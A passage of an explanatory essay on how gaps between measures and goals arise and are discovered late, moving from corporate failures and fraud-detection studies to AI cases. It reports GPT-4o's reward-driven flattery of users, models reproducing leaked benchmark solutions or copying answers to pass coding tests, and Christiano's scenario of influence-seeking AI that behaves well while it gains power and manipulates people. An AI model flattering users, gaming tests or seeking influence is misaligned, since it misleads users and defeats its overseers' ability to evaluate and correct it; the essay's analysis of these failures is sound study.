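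Staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from. No automatic control enforced the account's $2 million limit. While the router kept trading, the technology team tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. Those servers still had Power Peg too, so they began to fail in the same way, and the reaction added to the damage, as it did with SVB.

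From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. Staff missed a chance to discover the fault, but that chance lasted only an hour and a half.

Much of the cause was old. The unused code had sat on the servers since 2003, its counter had been broken since 2005, and Knight had lacked adequate controls since at least July 2011. The new parts were the reused switch and the missed server, both from the last days of July 2012. None of the old faults produced a wrong order before 1 August, so they had caused no hidden gap between what customers ordered and what the router did, and no earlier losses.

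Better monitoring of past results would therefore not have helped. Testing the old code in 2005 might have, as might a check by a second technician in July 2012. The SEC found that on the day, Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a second measure could have raised the alarm within moments of the first bad trades, and an automatic stop could then have prevented most of the loss.

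### Telling the cases apart from records

An investigator can tell these failures apart by reconstructing the true figures for a date before the trigger, such as a month earlier. If those figures match the published ones, the divergence itself was probably sudden. If they don't, the investigator can check whether people outside the organisation could have calculated the gap at the time.

| Case | Gap a month before? | Could outsiders calculate it? | What was sudden |
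|---|---|---|---|
| Satyam | Yes, about 50 billion rupees of missing cash | No, because the published accounts were false | Discovery |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Yes, about $15 billion on its bonds | Yes, from its quarterly report | Reaction |
| Knight Capital | No | There was nothing to calculate | The failure itself |

An investigator can estimate the damage the reaction caused by subtracting the gap that existed just before the trigger from the total loss. For SVB, the estimate depends on how long depositors would otherwise have stayed, so a range is better than a single figure.

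An old fault is easy to mistake for a long-standing gap between a measure and its goal. Knight's broken counter was seven years old, but the gap began with the first wrong order. Judging whether a gap could have been found earlier also needs care, because almost any figure looks easy to find once a disaster has drawn attention to it. Good evidence would be a dated calculation made by an outsider before the collapse, using only public records, such as Martin's for SVB. Madoff is harder to classify, because outsiders had good reason to suspect him but could not calculate how much money was missing.

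## How many gaps are never found

Satyam, Madoff and Volkswagen are well known because somebody eventually exposed them. A list of scandals leaves out every gap that nobody has found, so it makes gaps look rarer than they are. Depending on how someone compiles the list, it can also make gaps seem to last for much less time than they do.

### Counting too soon

Suppose 100 frauds begin every year. Each has the same chance of coming to light in any month, however old it is, and takes five years on average to do so. A researcher lists every fraud that began in the past five years and has already come to light.

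A fraud that began a years ago has come to light with probability 1 − e^(−a/5). Averaged over all starting dates in the five years, this comes to 1/e, or about 37%, so the list contains 184 of the 500 frauds. Most of them are the quick ones. A lag of four years can appear on the list only if the fraud began in the first year of the period, while a lag of one month can appear for almost any starting date. A lag of x years therefore counts in proportion to (5 − x)e^(−x/5), and the average lag on the list is

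5(3 − e) ≈ 1.4 years.

The researcher would conclude that frauds stay hidden for less than a third as long as they really do. The table shows the same calculation for other true lags, with the same five-year lookback.

| True average lag | Share of frauds on the list | Average lag on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80% | 0.8 years |
| 2 years | 63% | 1.1 years |
| 5 years | 37% | 1.4 years |
| 10 years | 21% | 1.5 years |
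| 20 years | 12% | 1.6 years |

The last column hardly changes as the true lag rises from five years to twenty. It can never exceed 1.7 years, a third of the period, however long frauds last. Covering a longer period helps only gradually. With a true lag of five years, a list covering twenty years would contain 75% of the frauds and show an average lag of 3.5 years.

Statisticians call this problem right truncation. If frauds have been starting at a steady rate for a long time, listing them by the year they were discovered instead of the year they began avoids the problem. This year's discoveries then include the right proportion of frauds that began long ago.

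### Gaps that close unnoticed

Even a list by year of discovery leaves out gaps that closed before anyone noticed, such as when a manager overstated profits and real profits later caught up. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, studied this problem for cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. In their model, a cartel ends when it falls apart or when the authorities catch it. If all cartels face the same odds of each, discovered cartels have the same average duration as cartels in general, but their durations can't be used to estimate how many others escaped.

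Harrington and Wei estimate that the average cartel has a 17% chance each year of either being caught or collapsing. If cartels never collapsed and the authorities caught 17% of them a year, the average cartel would last about six years, and the authorities would eventually catch them all. If the authorities caught only 2% a year and about 15% collapsed unnoticed, discovered cartels would still last about six years on average, but the authorities would catch only 12% of all cartels.

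Experts have missed this point. In 2014 a group of economists told an American appeals court that more than two thirds of cartels go undetected, citing studies of how long discovered cartels had lasted. Most published opinions put the share that authorities uncover at 10 to 33%, according to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*. Any of these opinions that rest on durations have the same flaw.

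Cartels that are easy to catch tend to be short-lived, and they are overrepresented among known cases, which makes the average duration too low. Many fragile cartels collapse before anyone finds them, which pushes the average up. In most of Harrington and Wei's simulations the net error was below 20%, so measured durations may be fairly accurate even when the number of undiscovered cartels is unknown.

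### The fall of Arthur Andersen

To estimate how many frauds go undetected, researchers need a group of companies that were searched thoroughly for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. After Andersen collapsed, journalists, short sellers and the companies' new auditors searched them for signs of similar fraud.

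The study compares 353 large American companies that Andersen audited in 2001 with 2,404 that had other auditors. It counts only misconduct that began before 30 November 2001 and was discovered between then and the end of 2003. Since nobody had expected Andersen to fall, the extra scrutiny that followed could not have deterred this misconduct.

Suppose that a share F of the companies in both groups had committed fraud, and that in normal times a fraud comes to light with probability d. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, the share exposed is F in that group and F × d in the other. Dividing the second by the first cancels the unknown F:

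d = share of other companies exposed / share of former Andersen clients exposed.

For example, if 9% of former Andersen clients and 3% of other companies are found to have committed fraud, the other companies presumably committed fraud at the same 9% rate. Two thirds of their frauds then stayed hidden, and d, the share detected, is one third.

Dyck and colleagues calculated this detection likelihood for four measures of misconduct.

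| Measure | Cases exposed, both groups | Detection likelihood | Companies caught in an average year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 21 | 0.29 | About 1% |
| Restatements, other than for clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 | 13.5% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 0.47 | 3.4% |
| SEC enforcement releases about accounting | 59 | 0.52 | 2.6% |

Their best estimate, 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), combines the first two measures, which cover the kinds of misconduct a new auditor is most likely to find. Dividing the 3.4% of companies in the lawsuits by 0.33 gives the study's main result, that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7 to 14%. The same calculation for restatements gives 41%, though many of those errors may have been inconsequential.

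The 10% figure applies a detection likelihood of 0.33, taken from accounting cases, to a wider class of fraud. Using the lawsuits' own likelihood of 0.47 would give about 7%. Dyck and colleagues prefer 0.33 because the lawsuits also cover matters such as undisclosed price fixing, which a new auditor would probably miss, so 0.47 is likely to be too high. That is a good reason to doubt 0.47, but it doesn't show that 0.33 is right for the wider class.

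"Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because companies nearly always settle such lawsuits before a court rules on intent. Zingales told Fortune (2023) that the data captured "the universe of financial mistakes".

The study also estimates what fraud costs shareholders. Earlier research found that a company loses about 25% of its share value when a fraud comes to light. For undetected fraud the study uses 10.9%, the amount by which shares in companies with suspicious accounts underperformed others in a year. Weighted by the proportions of detected and undetected fraud, the average loss is 15.6%. Multiplying this by the 10% of companies committing fraud gives 1.6% of all share value a year, or $254 billion in 2004 and $830 billion at 2021 prices. This cost estimate is less secure than the estimate of how common fraud is. A company loses the 25% once, but the 10% includes a fraud in every year it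 continues, so the loss from a long fraud is counted more than once.

### Were Andersen's clients typical?

The method works only if Andersen's clients, which included Enron, were no more fraudulent than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. The SEC had acted against 3.5% of Andersen's clients and 4.6% of the other companies. Two scores that estimate the risk of manipulation from published accounts were, if anything, lower for Andersen's clients. These scores are better evidence than the SEC's actions, because a lax auditor could have had more fraudulent clients without more of them being caught.

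Restatements were the exception. Among Andersen's clients, 16.4% later corrected misstated accounts, compared with 13.7% of other companies. The difference was not statistically significant, but if it was real, the estimated detection likelihood for restatements would rise from 0.34 to about 0.41. Utilities also made up twice as large a share of Andersen's clients as of other auditors' clients, while computer companies and banks made up a smaller share. Excluding the industries where Andersen was over- or under-represented barely changed the results.

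From 2004 to 2006, former Andersen clients and other companies had similar rates of exposed fraud. If the new auditors had only found frauds sooner, the other companies should have had more exposed in those years as theirs came to light. The similar rates therefore suggest that the scrutiny uncovered frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The comparison covers only a few years, so it can't rule out that the other companies' frauds surfaced much later.

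### Did the scrutiny find everything?

The calculation also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, which it almost certainly didn't. By one estimate, in about a quarter of cases the same audit partner moved to a new firm and took the client along. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds, the true detection likelihood would be 0.26 instead of 0.33, and about 13% of large companies would be committing securities fraud each year. Auditors everywhere also became more careful after Enron, which narrowed the difference between the groups and made hidden fraud look rarer. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their estimate of fraud a lower bound, but that holds only if Andersen's clients were typical. If fraud was more common among them than at other companies, that would push the estimate up.

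The new auditors would have missed options backdating, for example. A stock option usually lets an executive buy shares at the price on the day the company grants it. Some companies chose the grant date afterwards, picking a day when the price had been low. Nobody outside understood the practice until the finance professor Erik Lie published a paper on it in 2005, so an auditor in 2002 would not have known to look for it. Lie (2025), in *Twenty years ago, my research exposed one of the biggest corporate scandals*, recalls that the scandal implicated more than 100 listed companies. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1996 and 2005, 12% of listed companies had chief executives or directors who received options on the day of the month when the share price was lowest.

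The results also changed between drafts. In an early 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales concluded that only a quarter of frauds are discovered and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. By the 2021 draft, the figures were a third and 11%. The published 10% is in the same range, but the changes suggest that choices about data and definitions matter nearly as much as sampling error.

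### Other estimates

Most other researchers estimate hidden fraud by training a statistical model on companies that regulators caught, then counting similar companies that regulators didn't catch. *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 22.3% of listed American companies misreport in an average year in ways that regulators could punish. A violation lasts 3.1 years on average, so about 7.2% of companies start one each year, and regulators eventually punish only 3.5% of those. *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* (Zakolyukina, 2018) instead models a chief executive who weighs the gains from misstating earnings against the risk of getting caught. According to Dyck and colleagues, that model implies that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6% of manipulation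 is discovered.

These detection rates conflict with one third less than they seem to, because they partly measure different things. A fraud can come to light without a regulator punishing anyone, and a small breach of accounting rules is easier to hide than a fraud worth suing over. Models trained on known offenders also have to separate companies that rarely cheat from companies that rarely get caught. As *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (2014) explains, researchers can do this only by adding knowledge or guesses about which companies are easier to catch. The Andersen study avoids that problem, but it depends on a single event more than twenty years ago.

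More recent evidence doesn't replace the Andersen calculation. *Data Points*, from the American audit regulator PCAOB, covers 2005 to 2024. It reports that 29% of companies that made serious restatements had changed auditors in the year before, compared with an average of 11% of all companies. New auditors may have found the errors, but some of the old ones may have left because they already suspected something. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Media Auditor's End Puts Corporate Clients in Market Void* (2024) reports that hundreds of small companies had to replace the auditor BF Borgers after regulators forced it to close in 2024. Repeating the Andersen calculation there would be hard, because regulators had called BF Borgers a "sham audit mill", and such a firm could have attracted clients with something to hide.

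*The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies* (ACFE and Anti-Fraud Collaboration, 2025) surveyed fraud examiners, directors and others, who estimated that a typical listed company loses 2.5% of revenue a year to fraud of all kinds. Known losses at the respondents' own companies were 1.06% of revenue in 2024. The ratio of known to estimated losses, about 42%, is not far from the Andersen estimate, but the 2.5% is the median of respondents' guesses.

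The share of fraud that stays hidden may be smaller in money than in number of cases. *Everlasting Fraud* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a regulator who concentrates on the worst offenders, which lets companies with smaller frauds continue. *Fraud Power Laws* reports that the largest fifth of detected misstatements make up 92% of the total amount. If the hidden two thirds of frauds are mostly small, they contain much less than two thirds of the money. But they may not be mostly small, since the SEC failed for years to detect Madoff's fraud.

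### Gaps that nobody intends

The arithmetic of truncated lists applies to any gap, including those that involve no dishonesty. A list of school districts with inflated test scores would overrepresent those that happened to change tests. The Andersen method could work there too. If a test publisher went bankrupt, some districts would have to switch tests for reasons unrelated to their teaching, and researchers could compare their scores with those of districts that kept their old test.

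The figure of one third for fraud does not carry over to honest gaps. Fraudsters forge documents and mislead auditors, so an honest gap should be easier to find for someone who looks. But fewer people have a reason to look. A lawyer can earn a fee or a short seller a profit by exposing a fraud, while there is usually no money in discovering that a well-meant measure has drifted. An honest gap may also never face demands for cash like those that ended Madoff's scheme. No study measures the net effect of these differences.

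The restatement figures come closest, because a company may have to correct its accounts whether or not anyone lied. Accounting rules also define the correct figures. A school district has no comparable rules for what its pupils should know, so people can disagree about whether a gap exists even after seeing the evidence.

Researchers at the Carlson School of Management found that unintentional accounting errors help hide deliberate misstatements, because investors cannot easily tell the two apart. Where errors are very common, however, investors put less trust in reported figures, so manipulating them becomes less worthwhile.

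## Late discoveries in AI systems

Unlike Satyam's auditors, AI developers can keep every version of a model, rerun an old one and count what it does. Once they know what to look for, they can often trace a gap between the measure and its goal back through earlier versions. In several recent cases, though, they learned what to look for only after users or staff noticed something odd.

### An experiment with two scores

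Companies train chatbots partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. People are too slow to score every answer, so a *reward model*, a program trained to predict people's ratings, often does it instead. Its score is a proxy for what people would think of the answer.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of optimizing too much for this proxy. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. When they optimized a chatbot's answers for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. With the smaller model's score alone, they would have seen steady improvement.

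The large model only imitated human judgement, so the experiment measured a gap between two models. Researchers have since begun to track traits such as flattery in real models through the stages of training. In spring 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT without testing it for flattery.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call *sycophancy*. When someone jokingly asked about opening a cafe for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

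OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, gives more detail. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

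OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but invented numbers show how such changes can add up. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 25% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.675. A change that raises the share to 30% narrows its lead to 0.71 against 0.69. Two such changes together raise the share to 35%, and the flattering answer then scores higher, by 0.705 to 0.695. Training would start to favour flattery, though testing either change alone would have revealed no problem.

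Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it required before a release measured flattery. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who tried the update liked it, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries they were also more likely to come back every day. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just rewarded. The test was therefore a poor second measure, because a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it.

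The most independent check came from staff who talked to the model before its release. OpenAI writes that some of them felt its behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the model's sycophancy. If so, some staff had discovered the gap before the update reached the public, and the delay was in responding to it. Both accounts agree that OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test liked it. The company later said this was the wrong call.

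Users complained as soon as they had the update, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. For this update alone, the divergence was abrupt and took about three days to detect.

### Whether the flattery had been building

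The earlier version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it had improved in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other executives had received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Counting from the March update, the detection lag was about a month, and a less flattering default model, GPT-5, did not arrive until August.

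OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists reduced sycophancy among the model's advances. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary, quotes OpenAI's sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). In early tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The April rollback had removed the latest increase in sycophancy but left much of the rest.

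Some of the flattery probably predates any training on users' preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in several families of openly available models. Sycophancy rose from the first stage to the finished model in every family. In SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, most of the increase came before training on people's preferences between answers. That training added another 7.2 percentage points for Tülu 3, mainly on philosophical topics. Even the base models, which had learned only to continue text, often gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed.

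These results make it harder to say when the flattery began, but they are consistent with OpenAI's explanation, because a habit can exist before a new reward signal strengthens it. The measurements depend on other AI models to judge which answers are sycophantic, and OpenAI's commercial models may have developed differently.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) looked for a rise in sycophancy across the industry and found little. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and counted the arguments for and against whatever the user was inclined to do. Every model gave more arguments for than against. The earliest models were somewhat less one-sided, but since 2024 the upward trend has been small and statistically insignificant (p = 0.136). Their method gives each model a single score, so it could miss a rise and fall between updates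 of the same model, such as those of early 2025. They also scored only the first reply, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

The same study raises doubts about how much ordinary flattery matters. In an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, the chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it moved people away from that leaning, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. It also made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. People most likely learned from arguments they had overlooked. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked beforehand, 82% predicted the opposite. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, and people rated it slightly less useful and enjoyable.

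An average can hide rare but serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries could not establish how many of the crises would have happened anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an experiment with 1,500 ordinary participants would include about one such person.

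### Goblins in successive models

A later drift at OpenAI did almost no harm and was much easier to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. Nobody found this very alarming. Staff looked for the cause a few months later, when mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4.

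Staff started where goblins appeared most. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Staff then compared answers that contained creature words with answers to the same training tasks that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

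That didn't explain why goblins also appeared when nobody had chosen Nerdy. The staff tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop, in which the reward made creature metaphors more common in the model's answers, and some of those answers were then used as examples for further training, which made the metaphors more common still. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal habits. The explanation fits the evidence, but OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared, which would be the most direct test.

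OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came in time to correct later models, but GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to reduce the mentions.

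The divergence was gradual across models, with a jump at some releases. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 but says it may have started earlier, so the lag before anyone noticed is unknown. Finding the cause took roughly another four months. This was an easy case because anyone who suspects a problem with goblins can search for the word, whereas no single word would show that a model had learned to sound slightly too confident.

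### A coding test with flawed and leaked tasks

AI companies compare models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of a fault, and passes if its repair satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three assigned to each. The score became a standard proxy for a model's skill at real software work.

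In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, more slowly than before. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

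In most of these problems, the tests rejected correct repairs. One problem asked for a new feature in a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail. Other tests checked for features nobody had asked for.

Flaws of this kind make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found one that makes them look better. The problems and their solutions had been public for years, and models had seen some of them in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

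The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, and the leading model was already close to that. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained over six months. A rise of six points could no longer count as good evidence of better programming, although the 31 solutions don't prove that leaks produced the gain, because earlier models may have solved many of the same problems.

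The tests were flawed from the day OpenAI published the set, so the gap they caused began abruptly, 18 months before the audit. It mattered little while models also failed most of the problems with sound tests. The leaks probably grew with each generation of training data, and OpenAI gives no date for when they began to distort the scores. Because flawed tests lower a model's score and leaks raise it, any particular model's score could be too high or too low.

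OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another benchmark, Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and software engineers counted 249. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, four and a half months after making it.

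The top score appears to have been inflated too. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but by the lower count only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 passes came from broken ones. About 30 tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. That leaves at least 26 passes on tasks that were too strict, vague or misleading. A model could pass these by guessing what the tests required or by finding the answer somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

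Like the school district that changed tests in 1987, OpenAI had replaced one flawed measure with another. It found the second measure's problems much faster, partly because AI agents could now do a lot of the checking.

### Steady accuracy, shrinking variety

An accuracy score can be correct and still not show that a system is failing its users. If a viewer likes thrillers, each thriller that a recommendation system suggests is a good guess, so the system's accuracy stays high. But after twenty thrillers in a row, the viewer may stop using it.

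*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a recommendation system that gradually got worse while its accuracy measures looked healthy. People clicked as often as before but spent less time on each visit and abandoned pages sooner. Staff found the cause about one to two weeks after the decline began, when they measured how varied the recommendations were. In another system, clicks rose and content quality gradually fell for several weeks before anyone noticed. Pandey gives no data for either system, so these lags are an engineer's recollections.

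The figures in the paper come from a simulation of five weeks with 100 outputs each.

| Week | Kinds of output | Accuracy | Diversity score | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.200 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.200 | 0.979 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.080 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.080 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.030 | 0.867 |

In the simulation, accuracy stayed flat because Pandey held it constant. The diversity score fell because it is the number of kinds of output divided by 100, and Pandey chose those numbers. The simulation illustrates how diversity can fall while accuracy stays flat, but it provides no evidence of whether or how often this happens in practice.

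The entropy score measures how evenly the outputs are spread over the different kinds. It was higher in week four, with 8 kinds left, than in week one, with 20. The formula divides by the largest value possible for the number of kinds and, judging by the table, it apparently counts only the kinds still in use. The divisor therefore shrinks as kinds disappear, much like the moving baselines that hide slow drift from a monitor. If the divisor had stayed at its value for the original 20 kinds, the score would have been about 0.68 in week four and 0.32 in week five.

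### Evaluation blindness

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, offers a general definition of failures like these. A measure is blind to a failure if its readings look normal while the system is failing and no other measure in use raises the alarm. Let s be the state of the system and M the set of measures that its operators actually use. Then

δ(s, M) = 1 if at least one measure in M gives an abnormal reading, and 0 otherwise.

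A failure with δ = 0 stays hidden until somebody adds a measure, checks the outputs by hand or suffers the consequences. Bajaj considers M*, the set of every measure the operators could build from their available signals. If δ(s, M*) is also 0, the blindness is *structural*, and only a new kind of information can reveal the failure. If δ(s, M*) is 1, the blindness is *incidental*, because the operators could have built a suitable measure but hadn't.

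In 2023, a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited six court cases invented by ChatGPT. The citations looked real, so reading the brief did not expose them, but a search of a legal database would have. As far as anyone can judge afterwards, the problems in the cases above could also have been found with a different check.

| Case | Onset | Discovery | Reaction | A check that was possible earlier |
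|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's April update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025, or before release by some employees' account | Rollback from 28 April | A test for flattery, which the rival company Anthropic had built in 2022 |
| Goblins | November 2025 or earlier | November 2025 for the habit, about March 2026 for the cause | Nerdy personality retired in March 2026 | Word counts for each new model |
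| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 for the flawed tests, unknown for the leaks | Audit published in February 2026 | OpenAI stopped reporting scores | A closer review of unsolved tasks |
| Pandey's recommendation system | Unknown | One to two weeks after onset | Unknown | A count of different kinds of output |

Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is a bug in a popular open-source library for training language models. One step used an average over a whole answer instead of a separate value for each word or part of a word. The usual training measures looked normal, and a contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj counts this as structural because no reading from the training run could have revealed the error. But anyone could have consulted the specification, so the label depends on what counts as an available signal.

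Bajaj also collected 50 failures, 36 from public records and 14 composites based on anonymous reports from companies. Of the 36 public cases, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning that no alarm went off and somebody found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

| Type of failure | Public cases | Silent | Median hours to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 62% | 72 |
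| Connections between the model and other software | 10 | 40% | 48 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 100% | 720 |
| Infrastructure, such as servers | 4 | 0% | 2 |
| Changes in the model's behaviour | 4 | 50% | 120 |

The contrast between 720 hours and 2 hours is plausible, since a crashed server produces error messages and a bad benchmark does not, but it is a very weak measurement. It compares five cases with four, and several detection times are round figures such as 30 or 60 days, which suggests that they are estimates. All five evaluation failures are silent because Bajaj defines the category that way. Without them, the silent share falls from 53% to 45% (14 of 31). The 36 cases are also not a random sample, because court records and news reports over-represent severe harm. Even if they were, the 53% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

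Bajaj labelled all the cases alone. Pandey, whose work Bajaj cites, then labelled the type of failure in 20 of them and agreed every time, but did not check the detection times or which failures were silent. Bajaj discloses the connection, but also describes the flat accuracy and falling diversity in Pandey's simulation as empirical data.

Some of the cases have little to do with AI. Bajaj includes Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose faulty figures led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local post offices. Horizon was conventional software, so although people trusted a faulty measure for years, the case isn't evidence of how quickly anyone detects failures in AI.

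The collection leaves out failures that nobody has found. Bajaj suspects that evaluation failures are the most underreported type, because customers harmed by a bad model would rarely learn that the model had passed a faulty test.

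## Would drift driven by AI be noticed? The arguments and their errors

AI developers could correct the gaps in their own models once they had found them. People who study AI risk disagree about a larger kind of drift, in which companies, governments and the media hand more of their work to AI systems and the measures that guide this work stop tracking what people want. Some expect people to notice in time, because the change would be gradual and small failures would come first. Others expect the drift to continue until nobody can reverse it. Both sides sometimes confuse how a gap grows with how people discover it.

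### Why people might not notice

Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to persuade a voter than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to widen this difference, because it can try huge numbers of strategies and keep those that raise the measure. A police force could reduce complaints by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. Investors could own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into believing their money is changing the world.

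In Christiano's scenario, people at first recognize each problem, improve the measure and ban the worst abuses. As the economy becomes more complicated, these repairs become too hard for them, and they leave the work to AI systems that also pursue something easy to measure. Many ordinary people vaguely sense that something has gone wrong, but experts disagree about whether life is getting better or worse, because incomes really are rising. There may therefore be no single point when most people recognize the failure, and those able to act never learn enough to agree on what to do.

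The second half of the essay describes a sudden catastrophe. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so gains them more of it. Some would fail visibly along the way, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. But Christiano warns that if developers are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized failures to alarm people before one that is too large to recover from.

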